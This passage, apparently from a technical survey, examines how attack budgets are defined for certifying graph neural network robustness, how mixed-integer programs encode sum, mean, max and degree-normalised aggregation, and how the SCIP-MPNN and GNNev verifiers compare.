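With $s=1$, node $a$ has a budget of one and every other node has zero. Changing an undirected edge uses budget at both ends, so the only permitted graph is the original and the verdict is "robust" for every possible network. With $s=2$, only the pairs among $a$, $b$ and $c$ can change. All three are existing edges, so the attacker cannot add any, even though the definition of $\mathcal P_1$ allows additions. The attacker can delete any one of the three, or $ab$ and $ac$ together, which gives four altered graphs. With $s=4$, each node's budget equals its degree, so an attacker with $Q=8$ could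 delete every edge in the graph.

The fourth column of the table is a ceiling that no global budget can raise. Each undirected change uses two units of local budget, so the number of changes is at most

$$\min\Big\{Q,\;\Big\lfloor \tfrac12\sum_{v} q_v\Big\rfloor\Big\}.$$

At $s=2$ the local budgets add up to 4, so raising $Q$ above 2 has no further effect. Something similar probably happened on ENZYMES, where Hojny and colleagues, also using $s=2$, counted 334 robust graphs at a global budget of 6% of the edges and 331 at 9%. The attacker most likely could not use the extra budget, so the similar counts don't show that the network withstands larger attacks.

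When $s$ is large, the global budget is the only real limit. Atoms in organic molecules rarely have more than four neighbours, so $s=4$ gives nearly every atom in MUTAG a local budget at least equal to its degree. Raising $s$ from 3 to 4 therefore makes little difference. At a global budget of 1%, 43 of the 178 molecules in the comparison are robust with $s=3$ and 42 with $s=4$.

The formula also depends heavily on the node with the largest degree. Suppose twenty more nodes join the example graph, each linked only to $a$. The largest degree rises from 4 to 24, and with $s=4$ the budget of every node except $a$ drops to zero. No edge can then change, even though $b$, $c$ and their surroundings are the same as before. Citation networks tend to have a few papers with far more links than the rest, so small values of $s$ would give almost every node in Cora a budget of zero. Hojny and colleagues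 instead give every node there a local budget of 5.

Bojchevski and Günnemann tie budgets to degrees because well-connected nodes tend to be more robust. An experimenter who wants a test of even difficulty may well want to compensate for that, but a node's robustness is weak evidence of which edges a real attacker could change. If anything, the most exposed nodes in a fraud network are new accounts with few links, and a small $s$ puts those accounts out of the attacker's reach.

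The mismatch takes a different form in molecules. The atoms with the most neighbours have usually used up their capacity to form bonds, yet a small $s$ permits new bonds only between these atoms. An oxygen atom at the end of a chain, with one neighbour, gets no budget until $s$ reaches the largest degree in the molecule.

### What a percentage of edges means

For graph classification, the global budget is a percentage of the number of edges, with $\delta$ running from 1 to 10. The headings of the result tables in Hojny and colleagues show that they round up:

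$$Q=\Big\lceil \tfrac{\delta}{100}\,|E|\Big\rceil.$$

Rounding the budget up has a large effect on small graphs, because it always allows the attacker at least one change. For a molecule with 20 bonds, a 1% budget is 0.2 bonds, which rounds up to one bond, or 5% of the total.

The dataset statistics count every undirected link twice, and Hojny and colleagues don't say whether $|E|$ does too. If it does, the percentage is of a doubled total, but the definition of $\mathcal P_1$ still lets the attacker change $Q$ whole links, so the attacker can change about twice the stated share of links. The table gives $Q$ under both conventions for a molecule with 20 bonds and a protein graph with 62 links, which are close to the averages for MUTAG and ENZYMES.

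| Stated budget | 20 bonds, each counted twice | 20 bonds, each counted once | 62 links, each counted twice | 62 links, each counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3% | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5% | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 10% | 4 | 2 | 13 | 7 |

The published MUTAG results suggest that $|E|$ counts each bond twice. With $s=3$, 43 molecules are robust at 1% and 22 at 2%. The comparison leaves out a few molecules at each budget, and some may have timed out, but even if all of those were robust, at least 14 molecules must have switched from robust to non-robust. A verdict can switch only if $Q$ changes. If $|E|$ were the number of bonds, both 1% and 2% would round up to a single change for every molecule with 50 bonds or fewer, and a dataset that averages 20 bonds per molecule is unlikely to contain 14 larger ones. If $|E|$ counts each bond twice, $Q$ goes from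 1 to 2 once a molecule has more than 25 bonds, which makes 14 switches much more plausible.

The solver might in principle cancel the doubling by counting each bond as two units, but the 1% results are evidence against this. A budget of one unit would then allow no changes, and every molecule with up to 50 bonds would be robust, whereas 135 of the 178 are not.

So the stated range of 1% to 10% probably corresponds to 5% to 20% of the bonds in a typical molecule. This affects comparisons between verifiers, though it doesn't make any individual verdict wrong, since the program solved a well-defined problem in each case. For example, someone who reads "10%" and allows two bond changes when testing another verifier would be using a much weaker attack than SCIP-MPNN, which appears to have allowed four.

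### What could justify a budget

A budget should be based on a reason to expect the same prediction on every graph it permits. For images, the usual reason is that people can't see the difference. Graphs have no comparable reason, since most people couldn't tell by looking whether a citation network has lost three edges, even though a single edge may be important. The justification for a structural budget has to come from what the edges mean.

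The choice of budget depends partly on whether the true label stays the same after the graph is changed. In fraud detection, a fraudster's account is still a fraudster's account after they add links to it. In chemistry, changing a bond produces a different substance, which may differ in whether it causes mutations. If the true label has changed, the network should change its prediction, but a robustness certificate would count its failure to do so as robustness.

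Deleting citations can change the evidence for a paper's topic even when the topic itself stays the same. Suppose there are two equally common topics, A and B, and each paper cited has the same topic as the citing paper with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A paper cites three papers on A and one on B. Each citation changes the odds by a factor of 4, so the odds in favour of A are $4^3/4=16$ to 1. Deleting two of the citations to A papers makes the odds even. Deleting all three makes them 4 to 1 in favour of B, so the best possible classifier that uses only the citations should answer B.

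A network certified against three deletions at this node must still predict A on the altered graph. That is correct if an attacker produced the graph, but the same graph also arises naturally, and then the topic is B four times out of five. Certifying robustness beyond the point where the evidence favors a different topic therefore reduces accuracy on clean inputs. A network can avoid this loss only if it has other evidence that the attacker can't change, such as the words in the paper.

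Cora may be a case of this kind. The graph is so sparse that for many papers ten deletions, with at most five per node, are enough to remove every edge that could affect the prediction. Yet Hojny and colleagues found 2,223 of the 2,708 papers robust against the one rival class tested. Where the budget covers the entire neighbourhood, this means that no subset of the paper's citations, even an empty one, would make the network score that rival class higher. This certificate is strong, but it also suggests that for many papers the prediction depends mainly on the words.

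It also matters whether the altered graph could exist. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that adding or deleting edges in MUTAG easily produces invalid structures, but they still report that a single permitted change led to 12.7% false positives for their network with mean aggregation. An impossible molecule has no true label, so the prediction for it can only be compared with the original molecule's label. The result indicates how unstable the network is, but it's less clear that anyone should worry about this instability, since a chemist who checks the input would reject an impossible structure before it reached the model.

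A mixed-integer program could exclude many of these graphs. If $k_v$ is the largest number of neighbours that atom $v$ can have, the constraint

$$\sum_{u\neq v} A_{u,v}\le k_v$$

is linear and rules out any addition that exceeds it. Neither of the two perturbation sets includes such a constraint. It would shrink the permitted set and could turn some "non-robust" verdicts into "robust" ones, for the good reason that the only attacks were impossible molecules. It would not help with the remaining molecules whose true label differs from the original's.

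The attacker's access is often the easiest part of the threat model to specify, but the standard budgets represent it poorly. A researcher can add references to their own paper but can't delete citations from other people's papers. A seller can write false reviews but can't usually remove honest ones. In both cases adding edges is easy and deleting them is hard, yet the experiments on large graphs mostly allow only deletions. This restriction comes from the solver's limits and doesn't describe a plausible attacker. The results on Cora and CiteSeer are therefore better understood as a test of how much the network depends on the graph's existing edges.

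Counting edges can also be a poor measure of effort. Liu and colleagues build their Amazon graph by linking users who have reviewed the same product. A fraudster who reviews a popular product gains a link to everyone else who has reviewed it, perhaps hundreds of people, and cannot gain only one of those links. A budget of one added edge therefore allows mostly impossible attacks and excludes the simplest real one, posting a single review. The program can instead use a 0/1 variable for each product, tie all the links a review would create to that variable, and limit the number of products the fraudster reviews. It remains a mixed-integer program.

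Liu and colleagues come closest to a realistic budget in an experiment that doesn't change any edges. They let the attacker vary only one feature in the Amazon data, the length of the username, between 1 and 10. This range is easy to defend because users can choose their usernames freely. For the network with mean aggregation, they found a successful attack on 29.1% of the nodes.

### Choosing and reporting budgets

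The order of the following steps matters, because the cheap checks come before any solving.

1. Describe the attacker and write down $F$, keeping possible additions and possible deletions apart. If $F$ is a random sample of a larger set, report the size of both, and don't describe the resulting "robust" verdicts as robustness to edge additions in general.
2. Decide what one unit of budget buys. If a single action changes several edges, the program should count actions. If the graph is undirected, decide whether one link costs one unit or two, and give the solver a tiny graph with a known answer to confirm it.
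3. Add the constraints that every real graph satisfies, such as limits on the number of bonds per atom.
4. Compute the local budgets and count the pairs that can change in each input. Inputs with no such pair are robust for any network, so list them separately and leave them out of the robust share. A loop over the pairs is enough for this.
5. Compare $Q$ with half the sum of the local budgets (for undirected graphs). Where $Q$ is the larger of the two, raising it further won't make the attack stronger, and the results at several values of $Q$ are really one result.
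6. Solve for several budgets. Larger budgets only ever add graphs to the permitted set, so a prediction that is robust at $Q=6$ is also robust at 5, and one that is non-robust at 6 is also non-robust at 7. To find the largest $Q$ up to 10 at which a prediction is robust, a binary search needs at most four runs, provided that none of them times out.
7. Report $Q$ as a number of links, with its range over the dataset, next to any percentage. Give the rounding rule and the convention for counting edges as well.

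It helps to report the share of nodes with a nonzero local budget alongside $s$, since the same $s$ can allow attacks on every node in a molecule or on none. Using the same local budget for every node is easier to interpret and avoids dependence on a single hub. Reusing SCIP-MPNN's budgets makes sense when comparing a new verifier with it, whatever their merits, but the comparison should be based on the actual value of $Q$ for each graph, not the percentage.

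## Encoding a sum-aggregating network as a mixed-integer program

The budgets determine which graphs the attacker can reach. The program must also reproduce what the trained network computes on each of those graphs, using only linear constraints and 0/1 variables. Two operations in the layer formula aren't linear. One is the product of the edge entry $A_{u,v}$ and a neighbour's value, which is also unknown from the second layer on. The other is ReLU, which has a kink at zero. Each needs an extra variable and four linear inequalities. The weighted sums, the pooling and the margin are linear already, and the budgets need only a small rewrite.

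### Edges and budgets

The program has a 0/1 variable $A_{u,v}$ for every pair of nodes whose edge the attacker can change. For all other pairs, $A_{u,v}$ is a constant equal to $A^*_{u,v}$. In an undirected graph, $A_{u,v}$ and $A_{v,u}$ share one variable. The budget conditions contain absolute values, but the original graph is known, so each of these reduces to a linear expression:

$$|A_{u,v}-A^*_{u,v}|=\begin{cases}A_{u,v} & \text{if } A^*_{u,v}=0,\\ 1-A_{u,v} & \text{if } A^*_{u,v}=1.\end{cases}$$

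The global budget is then one linear constraint, and each local budget is another.

GNNev's variables represent changes to edges instead of the edges themselves. Liu and colleagues set $pe_{u,v}=1$ if the attacker flips the pair $(u,v)$, so every budget is a plain sum of these variables. The edge entry after the attack is $A^*_{u,v}+(1-2A^*_{u,v})\,pe_{u,v}$, so both encodings describe the same graphs.

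### The product of an edge and a feature

Let $x$ be one feature of node $u$ after some layer, with known bounds $\underline{x}\le x\le\overline{x}$, and let $z$ be what it contributes to node $v$. The contribution should be $x$ if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is present and 0 if it's absent. With $A$ short for $A_{u,v}$, four inequalities achieve this:

$$\begin{aligned} z&\ge \underline{x}\,A, & z&\le \overline{x}\,A,\\ z&\le x-\underline{x}\,(1-A), & z&\ge x-\overline{x}\,(1-A).\end{aligned}$$

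If $A=1$, the second line forces $z=x$ and the first line only repeats the bounds on $x$. If $A=0$, the first line forces $z=0$ and the second line holds automatically. These are called big-M constraints, after the large constant $M$ traditionally used in place of these bounds. The verifier computes the bounds from the network and the graph before solving.

The first inequality should be $z\ge\underline{x}A$. A text version of the paper by Hojny and colleagues has $\le$, but their slides have $\ge$, as does *Augmenting optimization-based molecular design with graph neural networks* (Zhang, Campos and colleagues, 2023), from which they adopted the encoding. If $x$ is 1 and has bounds −1 and 3, the wrong sign would require a present edge to satisfy both $z\le-1$ and $z\ge1$, which is impossible, and would allow an absent edge to contribute anything from −2 to 0.

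A programmer who copied the wrong sign would get false certificates. From the second layer on, the program would exclude every graph in which some neighbour's value lies above its lower bound, which is usually every graph. Because a program without solutions contains no attack, the verifier would report "robust" for almost every input. A quick test is to fix all the edge variables at their original values, solve the program, and compare the margin with the one the network computes. With the wrong sign, the program would usually have no solution.

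With the correct signs, the inequalities are exact whenever $A$ is 0 or 1. In the LP relaxation, $A$ can also take fractional values such as 0.5. For $A=0.5$, $x=1$ and the bounds −1 and 3, the four inequalities reduce to $-0.5\le z\le1.5$, although the product $Ax$ is 0.5. The solver can use whichever value in this interval lowers the margin most. If the bounds were 0 and 2, the interval would shrink to $0\le z\le1$.

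The valid combinations of $A$, $x$ and $z$ form two line segments, one with $A=0$ and $z=0$ and one with $A=1$ and $z=x$. The four inequalities describe the smallest convex region that contains both segments, so no other linear constraints on these three variables alone could tighten the relaxation with the same bounds. A tighter relaxation needs better bounds or constraints that involve many variables at once. Such constraints exist for ordinary neural networks, but Hojny and colleagues consider their own programs too large for this approach.

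In a purely structural attack, the first layer has no such looseness because the input features are constants. With $\underline{x}=\overline{x}=x$, the first two inequalities give $z=xA$ even for fractional $A$. Looseness in the products begins in the second layer, where $x$ depends on other edges.

### Layers, ReLU and the objective

Once every product has its own variable, the sum inside a layer is linear. Write $y_v^{(l)}$ for the vector that node $v$ has in layer $l$ before ReLU:

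$$y_v^{(l)}=b_v^{(l)}+\sum_{u\in V} w_{u\to v}^{(l)}\,z_{u\to v}^{(l-1)}.$$

The node's own term needs no product variable, because $A_{v,v}$ is always 1.

ReLU then acts on each entry of this vector separately. For a single entry $y$ with bounds $\underline{y}<0<\overline{y}$, the program needs $x=\max\{0,y\}$. Hojny and colleagues use a 0/1 variable $\sigma$ and four inequalities, which they credit to work by Anderson and colleagues in 2020 on ordinary neural networks:

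$$\begin{aligned} x&\ge 0, & x&\ge y,\\ x&\le y-\underline{y}\,(1-\sigma), & x&\le \overline{y}\,\sigma.\end{aligned}$$

If $\sigma=1$, the two conditions that involve $y$ give $x=y$, so $x\ge0$ requires $y\ge0$. If $\sigma=0$, the first and last conditions give $x=0$, so $x\ge y$ requires $y\le0$. When $\sigma$ is fractional, the relaxation is loose, as it is for the product. For example, with $y=0$, bounds of −2 and 2, and $\sigma=0.5$, it allows any $x$ from 0 to 1, although ReLU outputs 0.

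Many ReLUs don't need a 0/1 variable. If $\underline{y}\ge0$, the ReLU is on for every permitted graph and the program can set $x=y$. If $\overline{y}\le0$, it is always off and $x=0$. Tighter bounds therefore shrink the search as well as the relaxation, because each ReLU they show to be always on or always off leaves one fewer variable to branch on.

In graph classification, the sum over the final node vectors and the dense layer after it are linear, so they go into the program unchanged. Mean pooling would also be linear, since the number of nodes doesn't change. The same four inequalities encode any further dense layers with ReLU, because a dense layer is a message-passing layer on a graph with a single node.

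SCIP-MPNN's objective is the margin $f_{c^*}-f_c$, while GNNev has no objective and adds its condition on the rival scores as one more constraint.

### A complete instance

Suppose a target node $t$ has feature 1 and incoming edges from three nodes $a$, $b$ and $d$ with features 2, 1 and −1. The network computes a single hidden value by summing the features of $t$ and the nodes with edges into it, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. This value is the score of the predicted class, and the rival's score is always 0.5. The attacker may delete one edge.

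The input features are constants, so the three edges contribute $2A_a$, $A_b$ and $-A_d$, and the 1 from $t$ cancels the −1. Without any budget, $y$ could range from −1 to 3, and these numbers serve as its bounds. The whole program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & x-0.5\\
\text{subject to}\quad & y=2A_a+A_b-A_d,\\
& (1-A_a)+(1-A_b)+(1-A_d)\le 1,\\
& x\ge0,\quad x\ge y,\quad x\le y+(1-\sigma),\quad x\le 3\sigma,\\
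& A_a,A_b,A_d,\sigma\in\{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}$$

It has only four permitted graphs.

| Deleted edge | $y$ | $x$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| from $a$ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| from $b$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| from $d$ | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

The smallest margin is −0.5, so $t$ is not robust at a budget of one, and the solution $A_a=0$, $A_b=A_d=1$ is the attack. Deleting the edge from $d$ makes the prediction safer, because $d$'s negative feature was lowering the score. If the attacker can't change the edge from $a$, then $A_a$ is the constant 1, the smallest margin is 0.5, and $t$ is robust.

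The LP relaxation finds both minima without branching. Minimising the margin pushes $x$ down until the inequalities $x\ge0$ and $x\ge y$ stop it at the ReLU value. The relaxation's upper bounds on $x$ are loose, but this matters only when a higher hidden value helps the attacker.

For example, suppose the hidden value is the rival's score, the predicted class has a constant score of 2.1, and the edge from $d$ is protected instead of the one from $a$. Now $y$ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.1 and the prediction is robust. But the relaxation can set $\sigma=0.75$, which allows $x=2.25$ and a margin of −0.15, so the solver has to branch on $\sigma$. The smallest margin is 0.1 with $\sigma=1$ and 2.1 with $\sigma=0$, so the dual bound rises to 0.1. If the program used 2 as the upper bound on $y$, which is correct here, the first relaxation would already give a bound of 0.1.

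### Changes to features

The encoding can also cover attacks on the node features. Liu and colleagues let the attacker choose any value for each feature of each node within that feature's own interval. The features become continuous variables, and the ends of the interval serve as $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ in the first layer's products. Slides by Hojny and colleagues describe the same kind of attack, but Liu and colleagues say that SCIP-MPNN's interface doesn't support it.

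If the attacker can change features but not edges, all the $A_{u,v}$ are constants. The products disappear, each message-passing layer becomes an ordinary dense layer, and the problem is the same as verifying a standard ReLU network.

Intervals alone don't limit how many features change at once. In Cora, where a feature records whether a word occurs, the interval from 0 to 1 would let the attacker rewrite the whole vocabulary of a paper and even use half a word. A budget of $k$ changed words needs a 0/1 variable for each word and one linear constraint on the number of changes, exactly as for edges. For continuous features, a 0/1 variable $r$ can open the interval of a feature whose original value is $x^*$:

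$$x^*-(x^*-\underline{x})\,r\;\le\;x\;\le\;x^*+(\overline{x}-x^*)\,r.$$

The feature keeps its original value if $r=0$ and can take any value in its interval if $r=1$, so limiting the sum of the $r$ variables limits the number of changed features. Liu and colleagues found that changing even a single feature dimension flipped up to 75.8% of the predictions they tested on Amazon and Yelp for networks with mean aggregation.

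GNNev can handle feature and edge changes in the same program, although Liu and colleagues tested them separately. Allowing both is harder than allowing either alone, because the relaxation no longer represents the products in the first layer exactly.

### How large the program gets

The products make up most of the program in graph classification. Hojny and colleagues use three message-passing layers with 16 features each, with ReLU after the first two. The counts below are for a MUTAG molecule with 18 atoms and an ENZYMES protein with 33 nodes, which are close to the average sizes in those datasets. They assume that the attacker can add or remove an edge between any two nodes, that the input features are constants, and that the bounds do not fix any ReLU as active or inactive.

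| | 18 nodes | 33 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 variables for edges | 153 | 528 |
| 0/1 variables for ReLUs | 576 | 1,056 |
| Product variables | 9,792 | 33,792 |
| Inequalities for products | 39,168 | 135,168 |
| Inequalities for ReLUs | 2,304 | 4,224 |

An 18-atom molecule, for example, has 306 ordered pairs of different atoms, and each pair needs 16 product variables in the second layer and 16 in the third. Doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the number of products but only doubles the number of ReLUs. Doubling the number of features per layer doubles both.

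Liu and colleagues give a general upper limit for GNNev of $5N^2D$ real variables and $N^2$ Boolean (0/1) variables, where $N$ is the number of nodes that can influence the target and $D$ is the sum of the sizes of all layers, including the input. For the molecule above, $D=7+16+16+16=55$ and the limit is 89,100 real variables, about eight times as many as the program needs. The Boolean limit counts one variable for each ordered pair of nodes. It doesn't seem to include any for the ReLUs, because GNNev passes $\max\{y,0\}$ directly to the solver, Gurobi, which encodes it.

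The paper also gives a count of $8ND+2$ constraints, which looks too low. The formula gives 7,922 for the molecule, but GNNev needs two constraints for each changeable edge and feature to define the contribution, so the 9,792 products in the table alone require almost 20,000. The omission doesn't affect any verdict, but it matters to anyone who estimates memory from the formula.

Actual programs can be much smaller than these counts, because a pair that the attacker can't change needs no product variable. Such a pair contributes zero if it has no edge and $x$ if it has one. Small local budgets prevent changes to many pairs. In the seven-node example of the previous section, the attacker can change only 3 of the 21 pairs at $s=2$.

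The program is even smaller for node classification with deletions. Hojny and colleagues use a two-layer network with 32 hidden features. If a Cora paper has two incoming edges and its two neighbours also have two each, the program has 6 edge variables. It needs hidden values only for that paper and its two neighbours, which makes 96 ReLUs and 64 product variables. The 1,433 word features don't enlarge the program, because the verifier can multiply them by the weights beforehand, so that each edge in the first layer contributes 32 known numbers. The program's small size helps explain why SCIP-MPNN solves these instances so quickly.

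### The encoding's origin in molecular design

The encoding comes from programs that search for molecules with high predicted scores. Mc Donald's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Mixed Integer (Non-) Linear Programming Formulations of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), formulates GraphSAGE with ReLU as a mixed-integer linear program. Its formulation of graph convolutional networks has products of variables in the constraints. McDonald, Tsay and colleagues developed this work into a paper, *Mixed-integer Optimisation of Graph Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Molecular Design* (2023), published in a journal in 2024.

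Zhang, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing over trained GNNs via symmetry breaking*, extended the big-M encoding from GraphSAGE to every network whose layers have the form above with constant weights. They also tested leaving the products $A_{u,v}x_u$ in the program for Gurobi to handle. The big-M version reached a proven optimum sooner in 341 of 500 runs. Gurobi appears to turn the products into linear constraints itself, but the big-M version had fewer 0/1 variables after Gurobi's initial simplification, which may explain its advantage.

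This first general version used a single constant $M$ with $|x|\le M$ instead of separate lower and upper bounds. This makes the constraints looser than necessary after a ReLU, when values can't be negative. For a value of 1 between 0 and 3 and an edge variable of 0.5, the constant $M=3$ allows contributions from −0.5 to 1.5, while separate bounds allow only 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues introduced the separate bounds in their second paper and added the encoding to OMLT, an open-source package that translates trained models into optimisation problems. Hojny and colleagues used that code to debug their own.

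The symmetry-breaking constraints in Zhang and colleagues' molecular design programs don't carry over to verification. Four atoms can be numbered in 24 ways, and without these constraints a solver may examine the same molecule once for each numbering. The constraints exclude most of these copies. In verification, the nodes already have identities, because the budgets compare each pair of nodes with the same pair in the original graph. Excluding some numberings could therefore exclude a permitted graph that has no other copy in the program. If that graph were the only attack, the verifier would wrongly report "robust".

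The results from molecular design also show that a program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. Zhang and colleagues searched for molecules that smell of banana, assembled from up to 12 atoms or rings, using a network with two message-passing layers. With 12 building blocks, the simplified program had 4,023 continuous variables, 629 0/1 variables and 10,839 constraints, and only 9 of 50 runs finished within ten hours. Yet SCIP-MPNN solves most ENZYMES instances within two hours, even though the graphs average 33 nodes and the network has three layers. This is probably because a design program must cover every molecule that satisfies the chemical rules, whereas the verifier starts from a known graph with fixed features and a small budget of edge changes.

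## Encoding mean, max and degree-normalised aggregation

With sum aggregation, deleting an edge removes one term and leaves the others unchanged. Mean, max and degree-normalised aggregation lack this property. Suppose a node has three neighbours with values 2, 4 and 9, and the attacker deletes the edge from the neighbour with value 9. The sum falls from 15 to 6, and the remaining neighbours still contribute 2 and 4. The mean falls from 5 to 3, and the neighbour with value 2 now contributes 1 instead of 2/3. The maximum falls from 9 to 4, so the neighbour with value 4, which had no influence before, now determines the result. In a graph convolutional network, the deletion also rescales messages along other edges.

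A verifier that supports only sum aggregation would exclude many models in use, and accuracy gives little reason to prefer sums. In the networks Liu and colleagues trained, test accuracy differs by less than two percentage points across the sum, max and mean versions on each of the four node classification datasets.

### The mean

Take one feature and one receiving node $v$. As in the sum encoding, let $z_u$ be the contribution of node $u$, which equals $u$'s value if the edge to $v$ is present and 0 otherwise. Let $\tilde d_v$ be the number of neighbours after the attack and $m$ the mean. GNNev's constraints amount to

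$$\tilde d_v=\sum_{u} A_{u,v},\qquad \tilde d_v\,m=\sum_{u} z_u,\qquad \tilde d_v=0\;\Rightarrow\;m=0,$$

where $u$ runs over the current neighbours and those the attacker may add. The node itself is not in the sum because GraphSAGE gives it a separate weight matrix.

The left side of the middle equation is a product of two unknowns, the degree and the mean. The last condition is essential because the attacker may delete all of a node's edges. The middle equation then becomes $0\cdot m=0$, which any $m$ satisfies. Without the last condition, the solver could set $m$ to whatever value changes the prediction and report an attack that doesn't exist.

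Liu and colleagues leave the product $\tilde d_v\,m$ in the program, but it can also be linearised. Since $\tilde d_v\,m=\sum_u A_{u,v}\,m$, each term is a 0/1 variable times a bounded number, and the four inequalities of the sum encoding represent it exactly. This adds one product variable per changeable edge and feature. In either form, unlike for a sum, the relaxation is loose from the first layer on, because the mean is a variable even if every feature is known.

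### The maximum

For max aggregation, GNNev uses the same contributions and sets

$$m=\max_{u} z_u .$$

Liu and colleagues pass this to Gurobi as it stands and let the solver translate it. The usual translation has a 0/1 variable $\delta_u$ for each neighbour, which selects the one that attains the maximum:

$$m\ge z_u,\qquad m\le z_u+M(1-\delta_u)\quad\text{for all } u,\qquad \sum_u\delta_u=1.$$

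A node with five neighbours and 32 features needs 160 of these selectors. The relaxation is weak because it allows the selectors to take fractional values. With five neighbours, each $\delta_u$ can be 0.2, which allows $m$ to exceed every contribution by as much as $0.8M$.

In this encoding, an absent neighbour enters the maximum as 0. This is harmless from the second layer on, because ReLU has already made every value non-negative, and in the first layer if the features are non-negative, as word indicators are. With negative features, the published constraints no longer match the network. For example, if a node has a protected neighbour with value −3 and the attacker deletes its edge to another with value −1, the true maximum is −3, but the constraint gives $m$ = max(−3, 0) = 0. GNNev's bounds for this node require $m$ to be at most −1, so a program with both the constraint and the bound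 would have no solution for this deletion, and the verifier could miss an attack that uses it. Scaling all features to the range from 0 to 1 before training avoids the problem. The printed constraints also define each contribution from the receiving node's value, which should evidently be the neighbour's.

### Bounds under a budget

Both encodings need bounds on $m$. Liu and colleagues divide the nodes that could send a message to $v$ into three groups: protected neighbours, whose edges the attacker can't delete; removable neighbours; and candidates, which have no edge to $v$ but could get one. Each node's value lies in a known interval, and the attacker may make at most $q$ changes at $v$.

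To make the maximum as small as possible, the attacker deletes the $q$ removable neighbours with the highest lower bounds. The lower bound on $m$ is then the largest lower bound among the remaining neighbours. Adding a neighbour can't reduce the maximum unless the attacker has deleted all the others. In that case the maximum is 0, or possibly negative if the budget also allows an addition. The upper bound on $m$ is the highest upper bound in any of the groups, so the budget rarely tightens it.

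The mean is harder because every change also alters the divisor. The solution is to fix the number of deletions $i$ and additions $j$ first. With $p$ protected and $r$ removable neighbours, the divisor is then the constant $p+r-i+j$, and the largest possible mean is

$$\overline m_{i,j}=\frac{S_P+S_R(r-i)+S_C(j)}{p+r-i+j}.$$

Here $S_P$ is the sum of the protected neighbours' upper bounds, $S_R(r-i)$ is the sum of the $r-i$ largest upper bounds among the removable neighbours, and $S_C(j)$ is the sum of the $j$ largest among the candidates. The upper bound on $m$ is the largest $\overline m_{i,j}$ with $i+j\le q$. If the node has no neighbours left, the mean is 0. The lower bound on $m$ is computed in the same way from the smallest lower bounds.

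In Liu and colleagues' example, the budget is one change. The protected neighbour $a$ has the interval [0, 1], the removable neighbours $b$ and $c$ have [2, 3] and [3, 5], and the candidates $d$ and $e$ have [−3, 4] and [−2, 2]. The attacker has five options, including doing nothing.

| Change | Range of the maximum | Range of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 to 5 | 1.67 to 3 |
| delete $b$ | 3 to 5 | 1.5 to 3 |
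| delete $c$ | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| add $d$ | 3 to 5 | 0.5 to 3.25 |
| add $e$ | 3 to 5 | 0.75 to 2.75 |
| Bounds with the budget | 2 to 5 | 0.5 to 3.25 |
| Bounds without the budget | −3 to 5 | −1.67 to 3.33 |

The lower bound rises from −3 to 2 for the maximum and from −1.67 to 0.5 for the mean. The old bounds require attacks that exceed the budget. A mean of −1.67 requires four changes (deleting $b$ and $c$ and adding $d$ and $e$), and a mean of 3.33 requires two (deleting $b$ and adding $d$).

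Liu and colleagues prove that these bounds are tight, meaning that some permitted choice of neighbours attains each one. They prove this case by case for the maximum, and the proof for the mean relies on the divisor being constant once $i$ and $j$ are fixed. The best deletions then don't depend on the best additions, and the sum grows with every value in it. The best choice is therefore to keep or add the nodes with the highest upper bounds and set each node's value to its bound. Trying every permitted pair $(i,j)$ covers all ways of dividing the budget.

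There are at most $(q+1)^2$ such pairs, and the algorithm doesn't need to try them all. If it adds candidates in descending order, the mean rises as long as the next candidate is above it, and once the mean falls it keeps falling. In the example, adding $d$ raises the upper limit from 3 to 3.25, and then adding $e$ lowers it back to 3. A search that narrows in on the peak finds the best $j$ for each $i$ in about $\log q$ steps.

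The theorem covers one aggregation at a time and lets the neighbours' values vary independently within their intervals. In a network, the same few edge changes determine all of these values, so bounds that are tight at each step still become loose over several layers. For the mean-aggregating network on Cora with one deletion, the average gap between the bounds on a node's values before ReLU is 0.42 in the first layer, 4.17 in the second and 41.60 in the third. Without the budget, the third-layer gap would be 65.96. The budget helps less for max aggregation, where it reduces the gap from 58.00 to 50.94.

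### How the aggregation affects GNNev's speed

In an experiment with up to two deletions, Liu and colleagues measured the following average times per node.

| | Sum | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, all nodes | 7.8 s | 19.8 s | 32.1 s |
| Cora, robust nodes | 5.0 s | 11.9 s | 20.3 s |
| CiteSeer, all nodes | 10.1 s | 28.5 s | 15.2 s |
| CiteSeer, robust nodes | 7.3 s | 7.3 s | 7.8 s |

At this budget, neither nonlinear aggregation is consistently slower than the other. On CiteSeer, the robust nodes take about the same time under all three aggregations, so the extra time for max aggregation comes from the other nodes.

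Verification with max aggregation slows down noticeably at budgets of five or more deletions. Liu and colleagues suspect that Gurobi's internal big-M translation of the maximum is the cause, which seems likely given how weak that relaxation is. Edge additions on CiteSeer show a similar pattern with max aggregation. GNNev left 2 of the 3,312 nodes undecided after 300 seconds at a budget of one, 78 at five and 152 at ten, although the attacker could add only one sampled edge per node. On Cora, Amazon and Yelp, GNNev solved every addition task within the time limit with all three aggregations.

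### Degree normalisation

A graph convolutional network adds each node to its own neighbours and multiplies the message from $u$ to $v$ by

$$\hat A_{u,v}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}},$$

where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the current degrees. This is worse for a verifier than the mean, whose divisor depends only on the receiving node. Here the sender's degree matters as well, so deleting any edge at $u$ strengthens all of $u$'s remaining messages.

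With degree-normalised aggregation, the two-step neighbourhood of a target $t$ is too small for a two-layer network. In the four-node path $t-u-w-x$, for example, the first layer passes the features of $w$ to $u$ with weight $1/\sqrt{3\cdot 3}\approx 0.33$. If the attacker deletes the edge between $w$ and $x$, the weight becomes $1/\sqrt{3\cdot 2}\approx 0.41$, and the second layer passes the change on to $t$. The program therefore has to include this edge, although the features of $x$ never reach $t$. With mean or max aggregation, the same deletion would only change outputs at $w$ that $t$ doesn't use, so two steps are enough.

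### A bilinear program for deletions

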